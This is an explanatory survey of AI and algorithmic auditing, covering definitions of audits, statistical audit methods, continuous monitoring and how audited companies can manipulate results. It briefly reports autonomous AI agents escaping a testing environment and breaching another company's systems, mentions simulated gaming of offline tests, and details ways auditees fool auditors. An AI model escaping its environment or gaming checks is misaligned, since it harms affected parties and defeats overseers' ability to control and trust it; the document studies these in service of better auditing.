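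| Definition | Newspaper investigation | Company's adversarial testing | Management certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Accounting Association | If it tests a company claim against established criteria | Only on the same condition | Yes |
| ISO | If the newspaper sets and documents criteria | If documented, impartial and tied to criteria | Yes |
| Mökander | If it applies a norm set in advance | If it applies a norm set in advance | Yes |
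| Birhane and colleagues | Yes | If expectations are stated and the results can affect decisions | Doubtful |
| Lam and colleagues | No | No | Not on its own |
| Brundage and colleagues | No | No | As one part |

The newspaper does not meet the last two definitions because it has no inside access. Lam and colleagues think such investigations can expose real flaws but do not count them as audits. They note that journalists usually call this work "analyses" or "investigations", although researchers often cite it as a model of auditing. Verma and colleagues, for instance, call ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS an audit.

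Whether the adversarial testing counts as an audit depends largely on the testers' instructions. Most of the definitions require a criterion, such as a rule that a score must not change with the applicant's name. They therefore exclude testers whose only instruction is to find problems, though those testers may find something more important. Brundage and colleagues consider loosely structured testing essential for discovering new kinds of failure. They would let auditors use it inside an audit, but they don't think a company's internal auditors are independent enough to provide credible assurance on their own.

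The certificate easily meets ISO's definition but may not meet Birhane and colleagues', which requires an auditor to compare the reality of a deployment with expectations about it. A certifier might approve a company's procedures without testing any model. The two definitions almost rank the newspaper and the certificate in opposite orders.

### Why the disagreement matters

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes a real case that is hard to classify. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

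This investigation could count as an audit under Birhane and colleagues' definition, if the investigators measured OpenAI's conduct against some expectation. It is not a criterion audit, because the investigators had a list of questions rather than a set of requirements that a system can meet or fail. It also falls short of what Brundage and colleagues want, since the investigators had neither deep access nor the freedom to follow the evidence beyond the seven questions. OpenAI could truthfully say that outsiders had examined the incident, but a reader would need these details to judge how much the examination established.

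Legislators face the same problem. New York City's rules define a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" and bar auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires "independent auditors", but Birhane and colleagues classify these auditors as internal because they have contracts with the platforms. If a law requires an "audit" without defining the term, a company can choose the cheapest activity called an audit. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software for interpreting DNA evidence, adopts Birhane and colleagues' definition and warns of "audit washing", in which a poor audit lends credibility to an inadequate system.

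Researchers have not settled on one meaning either, and three papers published within about six months of each other use the term differently. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) contrasts compliance audits under the Digital Services Act with "algorithmic auditing", which examines a platform's behaviour from outside, and recommends using algorithmic auditing to strengthen compliance audits. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of TikTok, describes algorithmic audits as systematic assessments of a system's negative impacts on people's rights and interests. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses "auditing" to mean experiments that look for discrimination while controlling other factors.

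The different meanings of "audit" make results hard to compare. Suppose newspapers investigate ten systems they already suspect and find fault with eight, while certifiers fail five of 100 companies that prepared for their audits. The failure rates are 80 per cent and 5 per cent, but the two groups chose their cases differently, examined different things and applied different criteria, so the gap doesn't show that certifiers are lax or that the newspapers' systems are unusually bad. Pooling all 110 as "AI audits" would give a failure rate of about 12 per cent, but that figure wouldn't estimate the failure rate of any well-defined group.

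### Auditability

Verma and colleagues define auditability as the capacity of an AI system, including the processes around it, to undergo systematic and independent evaluation against standards set in advance. They distinguish it from transparency, which means that information about the system is available, and from explainability, which means that people can understand how it works. An auditor can apply the four-fifths rule without understanding the hiring model, as long as the company has kept records of outcomes by sex. If the company published the model's weights but kept no such records, the auditor could not apply the rule.

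Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues (2024), in *AuditMAI*, define auditability from the auditor's side, as the ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts for answering concrete audit questions about an AI system. The definition has four elements:

- The auditor is anyone with authorisation to examine the system, which leaves out the newspaper.
- The AI system includes people and organisational arrangements as well as software.
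- The audit questions set out what the auditor needs to know.
- The artefacts are the evidence, either static, such as a record of design decisions, or dynamic, such as logs from the running system.

They developed their approach on two projects. In the first, a federal agency used machine learning to extract information from environmental permits. Its staff wanted to know the system's average confidence for each type of information over time, which they could calculate from a log of confidence scores. In the second, a platform held health data for several small companies. Its operators wanted to know whether the system had checked patients' consent when it collected data, which they could not learn from such a log.

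Some of their audit questions, such as who created a model, don't involve any criterion. Answering them is part of gathering evidence, but an audit requires a further step under most of the six definitions.

On this account, a system is auditable only for particular questions. If the software company keeps outcomes by sex but overwrites old versions of its model, an auditor can calculate the ratio of 0.70 but can't rerun the version that rejected a particular applicant in March. Keeping everything creates problems of privacy and data management, as Waltersdorfer and colleagues point out. Someone therefore has to decide which questions matter while the system is being built, since a later auditor can't recover logs that nobody kept.

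## How can an audit be stated as a mathematical problem?

The written definitions leave open how much evidence an auditor needs and how often an audit may be wrong. Several groups of researchers have tried to settle both points mathematically. In their formulations, an auditor must decide from limited observations whether a hidden system has some property. The formulations differ mainly in what the auditor observes and when the auditor may stop. In nearly all of them, someone other than the auditor has already chosen the criterion.

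### The audit as a hypothesis test

Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat an audit as a hypothesis test, the usual statistical method for choosing between two claims. Let f be the system, and let g(f) measure how far it exceeds what a rule permits, so that f complies if g(f) ≤ 0. For the four-fifths rule, write M for the hiring model's selection rate for men and W for its rate for women. If men have the higher rate, the model complies when

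g(f) = 0.8 × M − W ≤ 0.

In the sample, the model selected 40 per cent of the men and 28 per cent of the women. If those are also its true rates, g(f) = 0.32 − 0.28 = 0.04 and the model breaks the rule. But the auditor has seen only a sample, and has to choose between two hypotheses:

- H₀: g(f) ≤ 0 (the model complies)
- H₁: g(f) > 0 (the model does not comply)

H₀ is the null hypothesis, which the auditor keeps unless the evidence against it is strong enough. Cen and Alur compare H₀ to a legal presumption. Presuming compliance puts the burden of proof on the auditor. If the auditor swaps the hypotheses and presumes a violation, the company has to prove that it complies.

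The weight of the burden depends on the significance level, which is the highest false positive rate the auditor will accept. When the auditor presumes compliance, the two rates that matter are

false positive rate = P(auditor finds a violation | system complies),

true positive rate = P(auditor finds a violation | system does not comply).

The ideal test has the highest true positive rate possible at the chosen significance level. If the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, the audit is an empty ritual of the kind Power described, because its result has nothing to do with the system.

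The choice of presumption can decide the case. The sample of 500 men and 500 women gives an estimate of 0.04 for g(f), with a standard error of about 0.027. If the model only just met the rule, an estimate at least this high would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, so an auditor who presumes compliance and tests at the common 5 per cent level can't reject that presumption. If the auditor presumed a violation instead, the company couldn't use the same sample to prove compliance.

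The observed ratio of 0.70 is well below 0.80, but it describes only these 1,000 applicants, and the test concerns how the model would treat others like them. The sample is strong evidence that the model selects men and women at different rates, but weaker evidence that the true ratio is below 0.80, because values from about 0.59 to 0.84 are all plausible. If the true rates are 40 and 28 per cent, the auditor would need nearly 1,400 applicants in each group for an 80 per cent chance of rejecting compliance.

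Cen and Alur use this framework to criticise New York City's bias audit rules, which require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not name a null hypothesis. It is unclear what the null hypothesis would be, since the city's law sets no minimum ratio. A test can reject a null hypothesis but can't confirm it, so if the auditor presumes compliance and the tool does comply, more data will not produce a significant result, except by chance. A company presumed compliant also has less reason to hand over records than one that has to prove compliance.

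The method requires a statistical model of how the evidence arose, such as the assumption that the applicants are independent draws from the population on which the tool will be used. Without such a model, the error rates have no meaning. The basic test also covers only one property at a single point in time. Auditors usually check several properties or repeat the audit every year, and Cen and Alur warn that reusing data across audits invalidates the guarantees.

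### Two sample-size calculations

Suppose a new version of the hiring model selects about 30 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women. The auditor wants to estimate the gap of 6 percentage points to within 3 points, with 95 per cent confidence. With n applicants in each group, the margin of error is

1.96 × √((0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) / n).

Each product is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, and 95 per cent of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its mean. A margin of 0.03 gives n ≈ 1,675, or 3,350 applicants in all. Halving the margin to 0.015 would require four times as many applicants.

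Even with 3,350 applicants, an audit would not determine whether this version meets the four-fifths rule. The estimated ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80, exactly at the threshold, and the plausible values run from about 0.7 to 0.9. A bigger sample would narrow that range, but if the true ratio is exactly 0.80, no sample size will reliably show whether the model passes.

Rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose the software occasionally crashes and rejects the applicant by default, and the company claims that this happens less than once in 10,000 applications. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no crash in n independent trials would be

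(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ,

which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 30,000. So after 30,000 trials without a failure, the auditor can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 47,000 trials.

The trials have to resemble real use. If the auditor submits 30,000 near-copies of one application, the calculation gives the same number but supports almost no conclusion about other applicants. A representative trial is also much harder to define for a system that answers free-form questions.

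### The (ε, δ)-auditor

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, define what a successful auditor must achieve and then ask how many queries this takes. A company holds a hidden model h. The auditor submits inputs, receives the model's decisions and perhaps an explanation of each, and finally answers Yes or No to the question of whether the model has some property. A score s(h) between 0 and 1 measures how strongly it has the property. An (ε, δ)-auditor satisfies two conditions for every model in the class under consideration:

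- **Soundness:** if s(h) > ε, the auditor answers Yes with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Completeness:** if s(h) = 0, the auditor always answers No.

Here ε is the amount of the property that the auditor may overlook, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing more than that. If the score is above 0 but no higher than ε, the auditor may give either answer. Query complexity is the number of queries the auditor makes before stopping.

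Yadav and colleagues mostly study feature sensitivity. In the hiring example, the auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. A pair is "responsive" if the model decides the two applications differently, and s(h) is the share of all possible pairs that are responsive. The simplest auditor tries pairs at random and answers Yes on finding a responsive one. If more than a share ε of the pairs are responsive, the chance of missing them all in T tries is less than (1 − ε)ᵀ. This is at most δ once

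T ≥ (1/ε) × log(1/δ),

where log is the natural logarithm. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 300 pairs are enough. Setting ε to 1 in 10,000 gives the 30,000 trials of the crash example, because finding a responsive pair and finding a crash are the same statistical problem.

Explanations can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. Suppose the hiring model is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features of an application and compares the total with a cut-off. A counterfactual explanation is the nearest input that would get the opposite decision. For a linear model, this input differs from the original in each feature in proportion to that feature's weight. If the explanation changes the entry for sex, the weight on sex is not zero, so the auditor can be certain after one query.

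The result is striking, but it depends on an idealised model whose features can take any numerical value. In such a model, the nearest counterfactual to a rejected woman might be an applicant whose sex is 3 per cent male. The answer also doesn't show whether the weight is large enough to affect many people.

Other kinds of explanation have weaker guarantees. An "anchor" describes a region around an input in which the decision stays the same, and in the worst case anchors don't help the auditor at all. For a decision tree, which sorts inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, the explanation can be the path an input took. The worst-case number of queries then grows with the number of nodes. Averages were much lower in the experiments. For one 1,030-node tree trained on credit-default data, the auditor needed 54 queries on average, compared with 905 for random testing.

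Auditing also needs no more queries than learning the model. An auditor who has learned h exactly can compute its score, so any method that learns h exactly in T queries can audit it in T queries. Often the auditor can stop sooner, once every model consistent with the answers so far would receive the same verdict.

The framework works only for properties that are "testable" from queries, meaning that two models that agree on every input must have the same score. This excludes, for example, whether the company had permission to use its training data. Apart from random testing, the methods require the auditor to know the type of model being audited. The guarantees also assume that the company answers truthfully. As with paired applications, sensitivity to sex is a different criterion from the four-fifths rule.

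Another limitation is that the model stays fixed during the audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that comprehensive audits can take months, during which the company may want to replace the model. In their version, the company tells the auditor which class of models the replacement will come from. A weak auditor has to find one model in that class with the same fairness value as the original, and a strong auditor has to find all of them. Preserving the fairness value is useful only if the original value was acceptable. Ajarra and Basu prove that both tasks are possible for any finite class, given enough data, but not for every infinite one.

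### Searching for groups that a model harms

An auditor who compares men with women could miss a group that is defined by more than one attribute. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an extreme example. Suppose half of all applicants are women and half are black, independently of each other, and a model has these selection rates:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
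| Black applicants | 100% | 0% |
| White applicants | 0% | 100% |

Men and women both have a selection rate of 50 per cent, and so do black and white applicants. An audit of either attribute alone would find no disparity, although the model rejects every black woman and every white man.

Kearns and colleagues therefore require a limit on unfairness for every group in a large collection. They measure the unfairness to a group as

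share × gap,

where the share is the fraction of the population in the group, and the gap is the difference between the group's selection rate and the overall rate. A model is γ-fair if this product is at most γ for every group. Black women in the example have a share of 0.25 and a gap of 0.50, which gives 0.125.

Multiplying by the share helps statistically because an auditor can't learn much about a tiny group from a sample, but it can also allow severe unfairness to small groups. In the original hiring sample, the overall selection rate is 34 per cent, so unfairness to women is 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. If the model never selected anyone from a group that made up 2 per cent of applicants, the unfairness to that group would be 0.02 × 0.34 = 0.0068. With γ = 0.01, the model would fail because of its treatment of women, but not because it excluded everyone in the smaller group.

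An auditing algorithm in this framework uses a second, slightly lower limit γ′. If the model is not γ-fair, the algorithm must, with high probability, identify a group whose unfairness exceeds γ′. If the model is γ′-fair, the algorithm must report that the model is fair. The algorithm's running time must grow at most polynomially in 1/γ′ and log(1/δ), where δ is again the chance of failure.

The main difficulty is computing time. Combining d protected attributes can produce 2ᵈ groups, which is 262,144 for 18 attributes. The amount of data needed grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to d, so an auditor could have enough records to judge every group but too little time to check the groups one by one.

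Kearns and colleagues prove that a search of this kind is about as hard as a known problem in machine learning, weak agnostic learning, in which an algorithm has to find a rule that predicts better than a coin toss whenever a sufficiently good rule exists. The connection is easiest to see when the overall selection rate is one half. Suppose some group has a higher rate than average. Guess "selected" for everyone in the group and "rejected" for everyone else. The guesses will be right with probability

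1/2 + 2 × share × gap.

For a group with a lower acceptance rate, the rule predicts rejection for members and acceptance for everyone else. A harmed group therefore provides a rule that predicts the model's decisions, and a rule that predicts them accurately enough identifies a harmed group. In the example, predicting rejection for black women and acceptance for everyone else is correct for 75 per cent of applicants, which matches 1/2 + 2 × 0.125.

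Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm can always solve the learning problem, and therefore the audit, even for simple families of groups such as those defined by combinations of yes-or-no attributes. However, this is a worst-case result, and machine-learning methods often do well on problems that are hard in the worst case. Kearns and colleagues used simple regression to search for harmed groups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and trained models that were approximately fair to the groups it could find. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up study found that common methods for making models fair often met the limits for single attributes but substantially violated them for combinations.

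*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proves that the number of queries an audit needs grows with the complexity of the comparisons between groups, even when the auditor chooses the queries cleverly and the owner is honest.

A finding that the model is unfair therefore deserves more trust than a finding that it is fair. If the auditor names a harmed group, anyone with the data can check the claim by computing two selection rates, whereas the reliability of a finding of fairness depends on how well the auditor searched for harmed groups. Someone also has to decide which groups count. Including every possible group would be useless, as Kearns and colleagues note, because any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong.

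### Audits that may stop at any time

An auditor of a working system receives data gradually and wants to stop as soon as the answer is clear. Ordinary tests don't allow this. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) explains that a standard confidence interval is valid only at a sample size chosen beforehand. Suppose a model selects men and women at the same rate. An auditor who tests for a difference at the 5 per cent level after each fifth of the data, and stops at the first significant result, will wrongly find one about 14 per cent of the time. An auditor who keeps collecting data and testing forever is certain to find a false difference eventually.

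Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, solve this problem by imagining a sceptic who bets that the model is unfair. The sceptic starts with 1 unit of money. In each round the model judges one man and one woman. Before seeing the decisions, the sceptic chooses a stake λ between −1 and 1. Let D be 1 if the model selects only the man, −1 if it selects only the woman, and 0 if it treats them alike. Then

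new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × D).

If the model selects men and women at the same rate, D averages zero, and no betting strategy makes the sceptic richer on average. The sceptic could still get lucky, but by Ville's inequality, the chance that their wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the auditor can report unfairness as soon as the wealth reaches 20, no matter how many times they have checked.

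With selection rates of 40 and 28 per cent and a stake of 0.2, the sceptic's wealth grows by a fifth in about 29 per cent of rounds and shrinks by a fifth in about 17 per cent. On average, it takes about 200 rounds, or 400 applicants, to reach 20. The sceptic would not know a good stake in advance, so Chugg and colleagues use an algorithm that adjusts the stake, λ, after each round. The expected number of rounds grows roughly as 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between the two selection rates.

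Those 400 applicants would show only that the rates differ. To test the four-fifths rule, the auditor could replace D with 0.8 × (man's result) − (woman's result), counting selection as 1 and rejection as 0, and use only positive stakes. The sceptic's advantage is then so small that even a well-chosen stake takes about 1,350 rounds. This is close to the nearly 1,400 applicants per group in the ordinary test, but the auditor can now stop early if the evidence is strong.

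Chugg and colleagues also let the auditor tolerate a gap of up to some size ε. The waiting time then depends on 1/(Δ − ε)², where Δ is the true gap. If the true gap is 12 points and the auditor tolerates 10, the audit has to detect the remaining 2 points, which takes about 36 times as long as detecting all 12, ignoring a logarithmic factor. Chugg and colleagues tested the method on credit, census and insurance data. Its false positive rate stayed within the guaranteed limit, and it almost always found unfairness sooner than repeated ordinary tests with the same false positive rate.

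In this form, the method can never certify that a model is fair, because a sceptic who fails to get rich may just need more rounds. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) uses two stopping boundaries instead. After each query, the auditor calculates the ratio of how well the best explanation with a violation fits the data to how well the best explanation without one does. The audit ends with a finding of violation if the ratio reaches the upper boundary, or compliance if it reaches the lower one. If the query budget runs out first, the audit is inconclusive.

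In their experiments, this often happened when the gap was close to the legal tolerance, which is probably where a company under pressure to comply would end up. Seeing the model's scores as well as its decisions sometimes saved many queries but gave limited help near the tolerance. Pitsiorlas and colleagues treat the two boundaries as practical thresholds and do not claim exact error guarantees for them.

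Many audits of generative AI are less orderly than any of this. Testers often write between 10 and 50 cases, choose each one in light of the last, and stop when they feel they have seen enough. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, work out what such an audit can establish. They define a failure mode as a sufficiently large group of inputs, at least 5 per cent of the total in their experiments, on which the system's average score is below a target q. They then test two null hypotheses side by side:

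- **The model's null:** there is no failure mode. Rejecting it means that the system fails.
- **The auditor's null:** within a budget of m observations, this auditor's strategy will settle on failure modes. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

The tests again work by betting. Suppose the target is 80 per cent accuracy and the auditor bets that accuracy on some group is only 50 per cent. Each wrong answer multiplies the auditor's wealth by 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625. Four wrong answers in a row would raise the wealth from 1 to 39, past the threshold of 20. If accuracy on the group really is 50 per cent, the auditor needs about 15 observations on average. The auditor may switch to a different group at any time without invalidating the result.

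An auditor needs longer to pass a system than to fail it. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test of the auditor's null hypothesis can do better than chance before the auditor has used the whole budget m. A pass is also evidence about the whole system only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failure mode whenever one exists.

The paper's experiments illustrate the danger of a weak auditor. They used a set of difficult science questions to test simulated systems that did worse on chemistry. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could demonstrate it with 15 to 25 observations. Auditors with fixed sampling plans often missed it and passed the faulty systems. Those passes were mathematically correct, because the systems had survived those audits, but a reader could easily take them as evidence that the systems were sound.

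Zhou and colleagues also audited a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Its output matched human annotations 88 per cent of the time overall, above their target of 83 per cent, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories, which an audit of the average alone would have missed.

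### The audit as continuous monitoring

Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, propose treating auditing as "monitoring constraint violations under uncertainty". One way to formalise this is to let the system and its users change over time, with fₜ as the system at time t, Qₜ as the population it then serves, and g(fₜ, Qₜ) ≤ 0 as the constraint. The auditor repeatedly estimates the risk that g(fₜ, Qₜ) > 0, given the evidence so far, and calls for intervention when that risk exceeds an agreed limit.

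In the hiring example, the constraint could fail without any change to the model. A recession might bring in applicants with longer employment gaps, or applicants might learn to write for the software. Feedback is also slow and partial, because an employer learns only after months whether a selected applicant was a good choice, and never learns this about most of the people it rejected.

Betting methods can cope with some of these changes. In one experiment, Chugg and colleagues used a fair model for 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one. The betting test detected the change and kept its false positive rate under control. Repeated ordinary tests sometimes exceeded their allowed false positive rate, even when corrected for looking several times. But the betting test is guaranteed to detect unfairness only if the gap persists, so it may miss a model that is unfair for a month and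 then becomes fair again.

The share of cases an auditor must check depends on how many cases arise. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) simulates a company that releases changes to a language-model system based on offline tests and later checks the real outcomes of some of them. When the company checked 40 per cent, it detected simulated gaming of the tests in 96 per cent of runs. Checking a small share can be enough when there are many releases, but a company with few releases has to check a large share to learn anything.

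A monitor also has to separate changes that matter from those that do not. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a monitor for credit-risk models that takes the number of defaults each month as given and tests whether the model's risk scores still distinguish good loans from bad ones. A general rise in defaults therefore does not set off the alarm by itself, so a regulator worried about a bank's total losses would need a different monitor. *E-valuator* (2025) applies similar mathematics to AI agents, testing step by step whether the scores from an automatic checker justify an alarm.

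Vadlamani and colleagues set out more a research programme than a finished method. Estimating the risk of a violation requires assumptions about how the system and its users may change, and no formula can supply them. An alarm achieves little unless somebody has the authority to act on it. Vadlamani and colleagues also list the lack of trusted specifications, particularly for safety, among the challenges.

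### Where the criterion comes from

Each formal account begins after somebody has made several choices:

| Account | Choices needed before the mathematics starts |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis test | The rule g, the presumption, the acceptable false positive rate |
| (ε, δ)-auditor | The property and its score, how much of it to overlook, the acceptable chance of missing more |
| Subgroup search | The protected attributes, the groups that count, the limit γ |
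| Betting and adaptive audits | The tolerated gap or the target q, the smallest group that matters, the budget m |
| Monitoring | The constraints, the level of risk that calls for intervention |

Cen and Alur say explicitly that they treat the criteria as predetermined. Ajarra and Basu add that a valid threshold is hard to define without knowing the social context. In some criteria, the choice is harder to see because it is part of a formula. For example, one definition of individual fairness requires a system to treat similar people similarly. An auditor can test this only after someone has supplied a numerical measure of similarity. If that measure counts a career break as a large difference between two applicants, a hiring model may treat them very differently and still comply.

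The dispute over COMPAS, a program for predicting reoffending, shows that an audit's result can depend on the chosen measure of fairness. ProPublica compared false positive rates, the share of people who did not reoffend but were labelled high-risk. The developer replied that the program was fair by a different measure, the reliability of its risk scores in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues report that an auditing tool confirmed each side's claim under that side's own criterion.

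An invented example with two groups of 100 people shows how this can happen. In the first group, 50 people reoffend, and the program labels 50 as high-risk and is right about 40 of them. In the second, 20 reoffend, and the program labels 20 as high-risk and is right about 16. In both groups, 20 per cent of the high-risk labels are wrong. But among people who did not reoffend, the program wrongly labels 10 of 50 in the first group, or 20 per cent, and 4 of 80 in the second, or 5 per cent. More data would make both findings more precise but would not settle which of them matters.

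Fairness is easier to formalise than safety, because regulations and decades of debate have produced formulas to choose from. Vadlamani and colleagues find that much safety research still relies on the idea that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". An auditor can't calculate a false positive rate for that criterion, because two observers may disagree about whether a violation occurred.

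## What can an audit establish if the auditee may cheat?

Meta's Ad Library is a public tool that regulators and researchers use to search for fraudulent advertisements. According to a 2025 Reuters report, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators were searching for, ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads it found. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) uses the case to show that a company that can see what the auditor is looking at can appear compliant without systematically filtering out scams.

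The usual statistical guarantees assume that the auditor is testing the same system that people use. A company can break this assumption by replacing the model after the audit, or by giving the auditor different answers from those its users get. These two kinds of cheating need different defences.

### Why a larger sample does not help

In the hiring example, the model fell 20 women short of the four-fifths rule. A company that changed 20 of its 1,000 answers (2 per cent) from rejection to acceptance, only for the auditor, would raise the ratio from 0.70 to 0.80. With ten times as many applicants, it would have to change 200 answers, still 2 per cent. The auditor's confidence interval would be narrower but centred on the wrong value.

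For criteria that limit the gap between two selection rates, Godinot and colleagues prove that the company must change at least

(gap to hide) × (number of people in the smaller group)

answers. Hiding one percentage point in an audit of 200 men and 200 women takes two changed answers. An audit that includes few members of a minority is even easier to falsify.

Some mismatches are accidents. Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation, and on another occasion the company gave researchers faulty data. The statistical problem is the same whatever the motive, because an error rate calculated for one system can't be assumed to hold for another.

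### The auditing game

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, formalised the case in which the company replaces its model after the audit. Their auditing game goes as follows:

1. The auditor knows which family of models the company uses, such as linear models, but not which member of the family.
2. The auditor sends inputs to the model, choosing each in light of the earlier answers. At this stage the answers are honest.
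3. The auditor estimates μ, the difference between the two groups' selection rates.
4. The company may switch to any other model in the family that gives the same answers to every question the auditor asked.

The restriction in step 4 reflects the fact that an auditor could repeat the old questions and notice a changed answer. Write h for the original model, S for the set of questions and μ̂ for the estimate. The audit is ε-manipulation-proof if

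|μ(h′) − μ̂| ≤ ε

for every model h′ in the family that agrees with h on S. In other words, the estimate stays accurate whichever permitted replacement the company chooses.

Random sampling can fail this test badly. Suppose 1,000 women might apply and the auditor asks about a random 500, of whom the model selects 28 per cent. This is a good estimate of the current rate for all 1,000. But if the family contains models with every possible combination of answers, the company can change its decisions about the other 500 in any way without changing the answers the auditor received. The true rate for women could then be anything from 14 to 64 per cent.

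Auditing is much easier when the model must belong to a restricted family. Suppose the model selects everyone above some cut-off on a test scored from 1 to 1,000. The auditor can ask about a score in the middle, then about the middle of whichever half must contain the cut-off, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find the cut-off, and any other model in the family would conflict with at least one of the answers.

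Yan and Zhang's best deterministic strategy extends this idea to other families. After each answer, the auditor discards the models that disagree with it, then picks the question that minimises the number of further questions needed in the worst case. The audit ends once the remaining models' values of μ all lie within 2ε of one another, and the auditor reports the midpoint. Under standard assumptions, no fast algorithm can carry out this strategy, or even closely approximate the number of questions it needs. Yan and Zhang also offer a more practical randomised algorithm, but it has to fit many models, which is slow if each takes long to train.

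A company may also object that an auditor who narrows the family this far has more or less copied its model. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* describes a compromise in which each query contains one person from every protected group and the auditor does not see the individual decisions.

### Models that can fit any set of answers

The capacity of a model family is, roughly, its ability to fit arbitrary answers. A cut-off on one test score has very little. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) proves that if a family can fit every possible set of answers, no querying strategy protects against replacement better than random sampling.

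They measure the auditor's exposure by the range of values that μ could take after a permitted replacement. For a family that can fit anything, the width of this range is

2 − (share of men queried + share of women queried).

The difference between two selection rates can run from −1 to 1, so the widest possible range is 2. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women might apply, and the auditor queries 500 of each and finds the usual rates of 40 and 28 per cent. The answers fix the outcome for only 5 per cent of each group, which narrows the range by 0.10, to 1.9. A replacement model could give the same 1,000 answers while selecting 97 per cent of all the men and 1.4 per cent of all the women, or 2 per cent of the men and 96.4 per cent of the women.

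The formula depends on how many people of each sex the auditor asks about, but not on which people, so the auditor gains nothing by choosing them cleverly. The same is true for an auditor who does not know the model family, since any set of answers is then possible.

Few real model families can fit every possible pattern, so Godinot and colleagues extend the argument to families that can match any answers on a limited audit set while accurately following another pattern on other inputs. Their framework assumes yes-or-no decisions, a finite set of possible inputs and an auditor who knows everyone's protected attribute. It also assumes that the company does not lie during the audit, so the limit applies even to a fairly well-behaved auditee.

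The experiments covered 500 configurations from four model families (linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and boosted trees), using data about students, criminal defendants and incomes. The auditor queried a random tenth of each dataset. Families with more capacity left more room for manipulation, and some came close to the maximum on the student and income data. The most accurate configurations were usually fairly easy to audit, though less consistently on the small student dataset. However, a company could usually switch to the most manipulable configuration and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

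That last figure compares the most accurate model in each family, so it measures how much accuracy the auditee gives up by choosing a family that is hard to audit. It does not measure how accurate a biased replacement would be, and a model that selected 97 per cent of men would be useless to most employers. The theorem describes what the auditor can rule out, but actual replacements would probably be much less extreme.

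### What the auditor already knows

A company that lies during the audit has more freedom than the auditing game allows. To catch it, the auditor needs some independent idea of what honest answers look like. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) call this the auditor's prior, and mostly study priors that are labelled datasets.

Suppose independent recruiters have graded 1,000 old applications, and the auditor submits the same applications to the hiring model. If the company hasn't tampered with the model's answers, they should match the grades about as often as other good models' answers do. If the company changes answers to even out the selection rates, it will usually introduce errors, so an unusually poor match is a warning sign. The auditor therefore tests whether the answers are fair and, separately, whether they are plausible.

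The dataset has to stay secret. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company that knows the auditor's prior can always find answers that pass both tests, if at least one fair and plausible set of answers exists. An audit that uses a public benchmark is therefore unlikely to catch a company that is prepared to lie.

Secrecy is not always enough to detect cheating. If the recruiters' grades already favour men and women equally, altering a biased model's answers towards equality may bring them closer to the grades, and in the paper's idealised setting the chance of detection falls to zero. The auditor must also tolerate enough disagreement with the grades to avoid accusing honest companies, which gives dishonest ones more room to cheat when the task is hard.

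In simulations with census records and photographs of celebrities, companies could often hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues then gave the auditor up to 5,000 labelled examples. In one of the four cases they present, recognising whether a person is smiling, the company could no longer hide any unfairness, but it could still hide some in the other three. Hiring is probably closer to those three, because recruiters disagree about who is a good candidate and may share the model's bias.

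### Comparing two sources

The auditor can instead compare the company's answers in the audit with its answers elsewhere. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, by Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, considers a company that gives auditors one interface and customers another. If the company alters enough of its answers to auditors to pass the fairness test, the auditor cannot detect the alteration from those answers alone. Researchers compared two sources during the 2024 European Parliament elections and found significant discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and what the public saw.

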